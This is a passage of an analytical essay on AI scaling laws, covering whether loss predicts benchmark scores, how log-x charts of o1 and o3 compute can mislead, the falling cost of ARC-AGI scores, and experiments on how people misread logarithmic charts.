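Most people use models that developers have trained further after measuring the loss used in the scaling law. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) examined whether the best model before this further training is still the best one after it. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning.

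Models with lower loss usually did better after fine-tuning. But in four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was smaller than the one that gave the best final scores on the reasoning tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609, while 0.3 gave 2.621 and 1.0 gave 2.706. Both higher-loss models did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

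By the Chinchilla formula, the larger gap of 0.098 nats corresponds to very roughly a 2.5-fold difference in compute at that scale. Someone who saw only the losses would think the third model had wasted more than half of its training compute.

Han and colleagues suggest that weight decay makes later training more effective because it leaves a model's internal representations better organised and less fitted to quirks of the training text. They had at most ten models in each group, and they warn that lower loss may matter more for very large models or very long training. Still, a few counterexamples are enough to show that a model with lower loss can get lower test scores.

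In a case from outside language, test scores fell during a single training run even as the loss improved. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes ten models, with up to 2 billion parameters, that learned to fill in hidden stretches of EEG recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 23 tasks, such as recognising sleep stages. Between the 29th and 49th epochs (passes through the data), the loss of a model called Atom-L fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's average score fell by about two points in the same way, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks.

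The reported loss appears to be the loss on the training recordings, which the model had already been through dozens of times. A model that is memorising its data keeps improving on that data while it gets worse at everything else, which is why scaling laws use loss on held-out text. Memorisation would therefore explain this result without refuting the idea that loss predicts scores. The researchers also picked epoch 29 because it had the best score of those they evaluated, which makes the later decline look somewhat larger than it was.

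Han and colleagues used held-out text in the weight-decay experiment, so memorisation can't fully explain the result. O'Neill and colleagues saw both problems during fine-tuning. After about two passes through the customers' examples, held-out loss began to rise, the grades stopped improving, and general instruction-following got worse.

The ranking of the EEG models also depended on how they were adapted to the task. The researchers scored each model once after adjusting all its parameters for the task, and once after training only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model. Of the 325 possible pairs of models, 80 changed order between the two methods, so no loss figure could have ranked the models correctly for both.

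### How large a gap in loss has to be

Whether loss predicts scores also depends on how far apart the losses are. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Mamba-2, a language model with a different architecture from the transformers used in most chatbots. Each had 130 million parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. One used the AdamW optimiser throughout, and the other used a newer optimiser, Muon, for some of its parameters. The Muon version's final loss was 0.017 nats lower, but its average accuracy over seven tests was only slightly higher, at 42.0% against 41.7%. It scored higher than the AdamW version on four of the tests and lower on three.

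Battalov and colleagues conclude that loss and accuracy "decouple" at this size, but their results support a weaker claim. Based on the standard errors they report for each test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the errors are independent, so a true gain of one point would have been hard to distinguish from no gain. They also trained only one model of each kind at this length, and models this small score close to chance on several of the tests.

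In Chen and colleagues' larger, 3-billion-parameter model, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average score by 2.3 points. At that rate, the 0.004-nat difference between Nexus and AdamW should have produced a gain of about 0.3 points. The actual gain was 3.2 points, which would correspond to a fall of 0.04 nats. The rate is rough because it comes from a single comparison, but it gives a sense of how much the training recipe can affect scores at equal loss.

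By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute from the scale of that experiment lowers the loss by about 0.16 nats, four times the effect of the recipe. Models that differ tenfold in compute would therefore mostly rank in the order that loss predicts, even if their recipes differed. Near 10^25 operations, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, the same formula gives a reduction of only about 0.044 nats for the next tenfold increase.

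If recipe effects stay the same size in nats, they would then be as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. None of these experiments measured recipe effects at that scale, and those effects may well shrink too. But if they don't, loss could fail to rank two frontier models correctly, even though it predicted scores well across a huge range of small models.

Loss has predicted test scores most convincingly when researchers kept the training recipe constant, compared models whose losses were far apart, and either averaged over many tests or chose tests on which small models already showed some ability. Most failures involved single tests, changes of recipe or model family, or further training after the loss was measured.

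### Reasoning from a score to the loss, and back

A flat score is stronger evidence of a flat loss at some score levels than at others. Suppose that a new model and its predecessor each answer 1,000 questions in the invented four-option test, so that a difference of about four points could be distinguished from sampling noise. If the older model scores 61%, a fall of only 0.02 nats in the loss on the answers would produce that difference, so a flat score is good evidence that the loss has hardly moved. If the older model scores 27%, the loss could fall by almost 0.10 nats, about as much as a threefold increase in compute would bring, before the difference in scores became detectable.

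Even in the steep part of the curve, a test score can be used to estimate only the loss on that test's answers, not the average loss in the scaling law. Anyone claiming a departure from the law has to measure the loss on held-out text of the kind used to fit it.

If a developer enlarges a model without changing the recipe, and its held-out loss falls by much more than 0.04 nats, its average score on a broad set of tests will very probably rise. The evidence doesn't justify much confidence about any single test unless scores from earlier models built with the same recipe already cover the steep part of that test's curve. When two companies' models differ in loss by a few hundredths of a nat, it is better to run the test than to infer the result.

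## Test scores plotted against the logarithm of compute

Many charts of AI progress since late 2024 plot a test score instead of the loss against compute. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement includes two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians. One shows accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, the points rise in a nearly straight line. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them.

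### What a straight line costs

A straight line on a log-x chart means that

$$S = S_1 + b\,\log_{10} C,$$

where S₁ is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 10 and the score starts at 20%. Ten units of compute give 30%, 100 give 40%, and 1,000 give 50%. If ten points cost a tenfold increase, thirty points cost a thousandfold one. The first ten points take 9 extra units, the next ten take 90, and the ten after that take 900.

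A gain of G points requires 10^(G/b) times as much compute, so halving the slope b squares that factor. The two lines for o1 have different slopes. Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that each chart covers a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with longer thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. Thirty extra points therefore require about 10 times the compute with longer thinking and 66 times with more reinforcement learning.

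Ord had already criticised such charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Readers are used to logarithmic vertical axes, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line represents exponential growth and so looks less impressive than it is. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, a straight line makes the trend look more impressive than it is. Ord thought many people were excited about o1 because they had misread the chart.

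### Repeated sampling gives the same line

Brute-force methods typically need exponentially more compute to make steady gains, and Ord wanted to know whether o1 did any better. For comparison, he used *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On several coding and maths benchmarks, the share of solved problems also rose in an almost straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, at least between about 20% and 80%.

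A little probability shows why this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance stays close to zero until N approaches 1/p, then climbs towards one. Suppose a benchmark's problems are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from p = 1 down to p = 1/10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly another quarter of the problems within reach, so the score rises by about 25 points. The model itself doesn't improve, and the slope depends only on how the difficulty of the problems is spread out.

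Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, but thought OpenAI's charts gave little evidence either way. The scores in OpenAI's text give a little more evidence. With one answer per question, o1 scored 74% on AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers therefore added only five or six points, compared with 30 for a tenfold increase in thinking time.

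Some of the difference is due to the ceiling, since there is less room for improvement above 74%. The odds of a right answer are a fairer measure. For each tenfold increase in compute, longer thinking multiplies those odds by about 4, while drawing up to 1,000 samples multiplies them by only about 1.6. Longer thinking therefore seems to use compute better than this kind of sampling. The sampling differs somewhat from the brute force in *Large Language Monkeys*, though, because an answer had to be picked from o1's samples without knowing which one was right.

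### o3 and the need for equal compute

In December 2024, OpenAI presented its next reasoning model, o3, using a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores with a logarithmic x-axis. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid of cells turning into another, and the test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

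ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the preview version of o3 scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% at another that used 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

Ord points out in his Forethought essay that the chart never shows o1 and o3 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. By his figures, solving a puzzle with the expensive setting cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve it for $3. A higher score at a far higher cost may come from a better model or just from a bigger budget. He says developers should test models over overlapping ranges of compute, so that readers can compare them at the same amount of compute.

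When he joined each model's points with a separate line, the finished o1 appeared to match its preview version at about a third of the cost. The o3 line also seemed better than o1's, but he couldn't be sure. OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which made the comparison even less certain.

ARC Prize's token counts strengthen his case. Both o3 settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, but the lower-compute setting took 6 samples per puzzle and the higher-compute one took 1,024. Nearly all the extra compute went into more attempts, and it raised the score by only 12 points, or about five points per tenfold increase in compute.

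That applies much less to the six-sample setting, which already scored 75.7%. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 such a result, and called o3 a genuine breakthrough. Ord and ARC Prize could both be right, because moving from GPT-4o to o3 is a different kind of improvement from increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024.

Ord later applied his equal-compute rule to two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its base. He drew the reasoning model's line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis and measured how far below it the base model scored at the base model's token count. This gap is how much training raised the score at a fixed budget, and any further rise along the line comes from longer thinking.

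| Test | Gain at equal compute | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longer reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the shorter, and users pay for the extra length with every question. Reinforcement learning also taught the model to make use of such long reasoning, so these numbers don't mean that the training achieved little.

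### Moving a curve left, steepening it and raising its top

Between 20% and 80%, a straight line on a log-x chart is usually the middle of an S-curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the form

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R₀ is the score before training, A is the top of the curve, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The same formula can describe how the score depends on the compute spent on answering. Each change that Ord discusses corresponds to one of these constants. The example below starts with R₀ = 0, A = 80%, B = 0.5 and C_mid = 100, then changes one constant at a time.

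| Curve | Score at 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units | Units needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 19% | 40% | 61% | 73% | 22,500 |
| Moved left (C_mid = 10) | 19% | 40% | 61% | 73% | 78% | 2,250 |
| Steeper (B = 1) | 1% | 7% | 40% | 73% | 79% | 1,500 |
| Higher top (A = 100%) | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 900 |

Moving the curve left divides the compute needed for every score by the same factor, here ten. Steepening it lets compute grow by a smaller factor for each further gain, but can make the model worse when compute is low. Raising the top makes new scores possible, such as 85%, which takes about 3,200 units of compute and which the other curves never reach.

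Ord considers a leftward shift of the curve a modest achievement when the compute required grows exponentially, and would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher maximum score. He compares steepening to alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect the result. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent is halved. He also cites a chart of machine-learning research tasks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which people's scores rise much more steeply with extra time than the 2024 models' scores do.

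### How reinforcement learning scales

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses the two o1 slopes to estimate what reinforcement learning can achieve. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for longer thinking, so raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% should take 10,000 times the compute, compared with 100 times for longer thinking. A chart in OpenAI's o3 launch video fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

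He then tries to convert this into GPT generations, counting each as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He cites two estimates that matching the gain from one generation takes about 1,000 times as much compute when the model answers. That is three tenfold increases, which correspond to six in reinforcement learning, so a gain of that size would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

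The result is very sensitive to its inputs. It would be about 15,000 if reinforcement learning were 60% as effective as longer thinking per tenfold increase in compute, and if a tenfold increase in pretraining were worth 1.25 tenfold increases in thinking instead of 1.5. Ord calls his figure an educated guess, and it relies on charts with no numbers on their axes.

Ord's point about budgets is stronger. Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that spending on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had matched spending on pretraining by July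 2025. Ord concluded that few cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning remained.

In experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues trained models on maths problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely followed the prediction.

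The study found that the top of the curve depends on the training recipe. A chart of one recipe therefore doesn't show what other recipes or larger models could achieve. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the estimated top from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the top. A larger model had a much higher top and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

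In the 16,000-hour comparisons, the ScaleRL recipe had a steepness B of about 2. At that steepness, going from 20% to 80% of the available gain takes only four times the compute, and another fourfold increase brings it to 98%. This doesn't contradict Ord's factor of 10,000, because his 20% and 80% are test scores, not shares of what one model can gain from one recipe. But the S-curve does predict a real plateau, whereas a straight line implies the same gain from every tenfold increase in compute.

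An S-curve and a straight line can be hard to tell apart on a logarithmic compute axis. If an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% rises from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute, it stays within about 1.7 percentage points of the straight line between those scores. After another hundredfold increase, the S-curve reaches 98.5%, while the line reaches an impossible 140%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both forms to two reinforcement-learning runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the line. The run trained on maths and code began to saturate, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths. A doubling of compute is also a very short extrapolation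 compared with the ranges Ord discusses, so there is little reason yet to trust either form far beyond the data.

### What happened to the price of o3's score

Ord used Epoch AI's estimates to reckon that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall from $3,000 to $3 would take about five years. In January 2025 his best guess was that AI would beat o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years, though he added that "we're talking years".

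The starting price was uncertain. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original price of the cheaper setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 gives roughly the $3,000 that Ord used. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a more expensive model. This raised the figure to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the figure using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens and got $4,560.

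ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its table after this last change. The row still gives $167 per puzzle for the cheaper setting on the public set, but the token count and the new price imply about $22. The table below uses the December 2025 prices for o3.

| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
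| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and ARC Prize verified the February result. Thirteen months after Ord's essay, a model had beaten o3's score by ten points for less than a fifth of what he thought a person would charge. The wait was within his upper limit of six years but much shorter than the several years he expected. At a fourfold fall per year, the cost would have dropped about fivefold between o3's announcement and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by a factor of almost 8,800, and the drop is even larger if measured from the March 2025 estimate.

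Much of this factor comes from the flatness of o3's curve. The expensive setting cost about 175 times as much as the cheaper one and scored only 12 points higher. A new model that scored 12 points higher with the same six samples would have matched the expensive setting at 1/175 of the price. The remaining factor of 50 is the fall in cost from $26 to $0.52. When a curve is nearly flat, a modest upward shift greatly reduces the cost of reaching a given score, so the flatness that makes extra compute look like a poor investment also makes later models look very cheap.

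Comparing models at a fixed price avoids this exaggeration. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost almost the same per puzzle, and the score rose by 23 points in three months. Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (2026) reports that Google kept the price of input tokens the same, so a price cut is unlikely to explain the improvement. It also reports that the score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. Chollet and colleagues report that an outside company achieved half that gain with Gemini 3 Pro, from 31% to 54%, by having it repeatedly refine its answers, which raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

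One model's curve shows how much a larger budget raises the score at a single date. Measuring how fast the curve shifts over time requires curves from at least two dates. If the slope is b points per tenfold increase in compute and costs fall by a factor of m each year, the score at a fixed budget rises by b·log₁₀(m) points a year. With o1's slope of 30 points and Ord's fourfold annual fall in costs, the score rises by 18 points a year.

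ARC-AGI-1 may exaggerate how fast AI is improving in general. ARC Prize has had to send the puzzles it uses for these scores through commercial services, so they could have leaked. Chollet and colleagues argue that models' reasoning still depends heavily on what their training covered, and that this has led to new forms of contamination. Scores also can't rise much further, since ARC Prize's *Results* page lists several 2026 models at 98.5%.

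Ord was right about the evidence he had in January 2025. The o3 that OpenAI released that April was a different model, and The Decoder reports that it scored only 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. Anyone who treated the December result as three months of ordinary progress would have expected too much from that release. Ord wrongly assumed that the cost of this score would fall at the average rate for training, though he warned that the rate for answering might differ.

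### When exponential costs are worth paying

In *Three Observations*, Altman responded to logarithmic returns by arguing that value grows much faster than intelligence. On the o1 slopes, gaining ten points takes about 2.2 times the compute per answer, or about 4 times the reinforcement-learning compute. For value to keep up, every ten points would have to at least double the worth of an answer in the first case and quadruple the worth of the model in the second. That may be true of some work. If each failure takes an expert a day to find, a program that runs correctly 90% of the time might be worth far more than twice as much as one that runs correctly 80% of the time. But the claim can't apply to test scores indefinitely, because they stop at 100%.

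Another objection to Ord is that some answers are valuable only if they are right, so crossing a threshold can justify a huge cost. Suppose an attempt at an open research problem costs $100 and succeeds once in a thousand tries. The expected cost of a solution is $100,000, which could be worth paying for a new drug target or an important proof. Because the problem only has to be solved once, Ord's worry that the cost recurs with every question doesn't apply.

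The objection works best when someone can check answers cheaply, because otherwise no one can pick out the one success from the 999 failures. It also requires the model to have a reasonable chance of success. If that chance is one in a billion, the same calculation gives $100 billion. The buyer also has to want the answer soon, because prices fall. Someone who paid $4,560 for an attempt at an ARC puzzle in December 2024 could have bought a better chance of solving it for 52 cents fourteen months later.

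Thresholds also matter for judging whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. In remarks quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that most safety frameworks were written before extra thinking time made much difference. He proposes measuring what a model can do with a stated budget, such as $1,000, and a good system for spending it. A score at the default setting could miss abilities that anyone with enough money can already buy.

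## Experiments on how people read logarithmic charts

Ord thought many people were excited about o1 because they had misread its charts. Researchers have tested whether readers make this kind of mistake, mostly using charts of COVID-19 and, in one case, of animal populations. Participants often made mistakes when reading amounts or changes off a logarithmic axis, though some forecast better with one. None of these experiments used a chart of loss or test scores against compute, so applying their results to AI charts requires some inference.

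### Reading what a chart shows

*Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) tested the charts most similar to scaling-law charts, with logarithms on both axes. It surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each respondent was randomly assigned either linear or log-log charts. On an overall measure, 93% read the linear charts correctly, against 56% for the log-log charts. The gap was much wider on some single questions, such as 86% against 9%. Ecologists are familiar with logarithmic axes, which appeared in 22% of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015.

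An earlier conference abstract, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2017), gives preliminary results for each task. The questions were about rabbit and chipmunk populations at different distances from the edge of a habitat. On either scale, 98–99% of respondents could tell whether a population rose or fell. But when they were asked whether the change was speeding up, constant or slowing down, 91% were right with a linear scale and only 30% with a logarithmic one. For scaling laws, this mistake matters most, because anyone who mistakes the straight line on a log-log chart for constant change will miss the diminishing returns.

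Menge describes another common error in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, his account of the survey. On log-log axes, most respondents thought that the rabbit population always changed less steeply than the chipmunk population. On linear axes, most saw correctly that one changed more steeply at short distances and the other at longer ones. Readers could make the same mistake when comparing two scaling laws. Suppose two families of models both have a loss of 3.00 at one unit of compute, with exponents of 0.05 and 0.10. On a log-log chart, the second family's line is twice as steep everywhere, but beyond about a million units of compute, one more unit lowers the first family's loss more.

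The ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them, and Menge's team found no differences by age, gender or career stage. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee mistook distances of 1 to 100 metres on its axes for 10^1 to 10^100.

The charts in the COVID-19 experiments had dates on the horizontal axis and used a logarithmic scale only on the vertical one. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's total deaths to date and asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had increased more. With a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, but with a logarithmic axis only 41% did. That is worse than guessing, so the shape of the curve probably led people to the wrong answer. On a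 logarithmic axis, the same number of extra deaths takes up less height later in an outbreak, which makes the later week's increase look too small. The logarithmic group did even worse with an invented disease, where people couldn't rely on the news. The regression coefficients imply that only 10% of them were right, against 92% of the linear group.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 students in Lithuania with made-up COVID-19 cases in three countries. In one question, students had to give the value of a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis this is about 300, but many answered 500, as if the axis were linear. Computer science students did no better than language students, though they were more confident.

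The percentages of correct answers in these studies are as follows (the figures from the 2017 survey are preliminary):

| Task | Study | Logarithmic axis | Correct with linear axes | Correct with logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which population changes more steeply | Menge and colleagues | Both | 86% | 32% |
| Population size at the habitat's edge (positive, zero or negative) | Menge and colleagues | Both | 92% | 43% |
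| Whether change is speeding up or slowing down | Menge and colleagues | Both | 91% | 30% |
| Which week had the larger increase in deaths | Romano and colleagues | Vertical | 84% | 41% |
| Value of a point between two labels | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Vertical | 86% | 42% |
| Which day had the larger increase in cases | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Vertical | 95% | 42% |
| Whether the gap between two countries grew | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Vertical | 93% | 54% |
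| Which of two countries a third will follow | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | Vertical | 60% | 96% |

### Forecasting from a chart

The last row shows the opposite result. The logarithmic axis made it much easier to see that the Czech Republic's cases were following Spain's curve with a delay. When the students forecast the number of Czech cases, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

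Logarithmic axes also improved forecasts in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, in which Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Half of the charts had a logarithmic vertical axis and half had a linear one. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, forecasts were close to the truth on logarithmic charts but too low on linear ones. When cases grew faster, forecasts were too low on both. The worst underestimates came from linear charts whose vertical axis went up to 10,000 instead of 1,000, which squashed the curve towards the bottom. The axis range made no difference to forecasts from logarithmic charts.

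Romano and colleagues got the opposite result. People who saw the logarithmic chart forecast an average of 71,250 deaths a week later, and those who saw the linear chart forecast 63,429. The actual number was 54,256. The researchers suspect that the larger number at the top of the logarithmic axis raised people's estimates.

A simpler explanation that would fit both results is that people extend the line they see, so they forecast best on axes where the data are nearly straight. Hutzler's epidemics grew almost exponentially, so they were nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. US deaths in April 2020 were growing more slowly than exponentially, so their curve was bending on a logarithmic chart and a straight extension would have been too high. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, a log-log chart should help people forecast loss as long as the power law has no floor,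 which would bend the line.

The results of Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, are less clear. In two of their studies, with 266 and 403 online workers, forecasts up to ten days ahead had larger errors when the vertical axis was logarithmic. But their preregistered tests found no significant difference, and they switched to another analysis because their original rule for outliers had removed almost none. People with logarithmic charts guessed too high more often than the others in the first study, but less often in the second. On both kinds of chart, over 70% of forecasts were too low.

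In another study, 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. Using a logarithmic chart did not make people significantly more accurate, even though it should make the task easy, since the country with the steepest line is the one whose cases will double soonest.

### When misreading changes opinions and when it doesn't

A logarithmic vertical axis also made growth seem slower. In one of Ryan and Evers's studies, 265 people rated the growth and danger of COVID-19 on seven-point scales. The average rating for growth was 5.3 with linear charts and 4.5 with logarithmic ones. The ratings were much closer for danger (5.85 and 5.67) and for the need for strict government measures (5.42 and 5.16). This study found no difference in people's plans to wear masks or keep their distance, but a larger study with a more sensitive question found one.

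Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that the chart's scale had no effect on opinions. They divided 2,500 Canadians into three groups, which saw a linear chart of the country's cases, a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, or no chart. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

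Sevi and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the evidence of misreading, because they never tested whether people understood the charts. People who saw no chart responded no differently, so the choice of axis had little chance to matter. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of both kinds of chart. 54% gave the stay-at-home instruction the highest possible rating, which left little room for a more alarming chart to increase support. People may also need to know only that cases are rising to support a lockdown, and nearly everyone can see that on either kind of chart.

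Romano and colleagues also report effects on policy preferences, but the evidence for these is weaker than for their results on comprehension. A simple comparison of the two groups shows no significant difference in support for closing businesses, the preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to fund them. Differences appear only when the analysis adjusts for other variables, including whether each person had understood the chart. Since the axis affected understanding, this adjustment can create a difference between groups that were alike at the start. The simple comparison is safer in a randomised experiment, and it agrees with the Canadian result.

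Opinions about AI scaling may be easier to change than opinions about the pandemic were in April 2020, since few people have thought about scaling as much. But someone who firmly believes that AI has plateaued could misread a scaling chart without the misreading affecting that belief.

### From epidemics to scaling charts

Most of these studies used a logarithmic vertical axis, whereas the charts of o1's scores had a logarithmic horizontal axis. Readers of the COVID-19 charts who treat equal distances as equal amounts will underestimate how fast deaths are growing. On the o1 charts, the same mistake would make them underestimate how fast compute is growing and so overestimate the returns, as Ord suspected.

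That is an inference from experiments on other charts. Menge's team also wanted to test charts with only one logarithmic axis but left them out to keep the survey manageable. The COVID-19 results apply more directly to charts of training compute by year, which usually have a logarithmic vertical axis and dates along the bottom.

The ecologists' results apply more directly to log-log charts of loss, because the charts they read also had two logarithmic axes. Machine-learning researchers may read such charts better because they see them so often, but the ecologists were also experienced, and their confidence did not indicate whether they understood the charts.

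None of the experiments tested whether people who see a loss curve flatten on linear axes conclude that the scaling law has stopped holding. The nearest evidence is that 40% of Melnik-Leroy's linear group failed to see that the Czech Republic was on Spain's curve at an earlier stage. Hutzler also found that changing only the range of a linear axis changed what people expected to happen next. Both studies used rising curves, and people may judge falling ones differently.

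### What helped readers

Short lessons have helped some readers more than others. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two slides explaining the chart, added tick labels and gridlines, and asked the same questions again. Among students with the logarithmic chart, correct answers to the halfway-point question rose from 35% to 89% for computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% for language students. On the question about which day had the larger increase, both groups started at 42%, and computer science students rose to 96% and language students to 73%. The lesson for the linear chart raised correct answers from 61% to 93% on the question about which country the Czech Republic would follow.

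These gains may overstate the value of the lesson. The students answered the same questions about the same data both times, and no comparison group answered twice without a lesson. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues acknowledge that the slides may simply have made people look more carefully. The students also received the slides and the extra labels together, so the results don't show which helped.

Ryan and Evers had some of their 739 participants watch an explanation of logarithmic scales lasting under two minutes, while a comparison group watched a painter describe how to paint a landscape. The explanation reduced the effect of the logarithmic axis on ratings of growth and danger but did not remove it. In another study, they explained linear and logarithmic charts at the end, and only 43% of participants could then identify the main feature of a logarithmic chart.

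Few experiments have tested the obvious remedy of showing both scales. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) recommends a linear chart, or at least both. In the comments below that post, the researchers say they considered adding a group that saw both, but preferred to keep the other groups large. They had expected people to rely on the linear chart and ignore the other. A reader objected that their questions, all about changes over about a week, favoured linear charts, and that the logarithmic chart had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers agreed that different questions or a better-labelled chart might change the result.

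*Beyond Log Scales* (Batziakoudi, Rey and Fekete, 2025) looks for alternatives to logarithmic bar charts for presenting data to the public when values differ by several orders of magnitude.

Better labels are the easiest of these remedies to apply to AI charts. In the 2017 survey, 84% of ecologists preferred a logarithmic axis labelled with ordinary values, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, to one labelled with the exponents −1, 0 and 1, although this does not prove that they understood it better. Either kind of label would have improved the o1 charts, whose compute axes had no numbers.

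## Reports that scaling had stalled, checked against the laws

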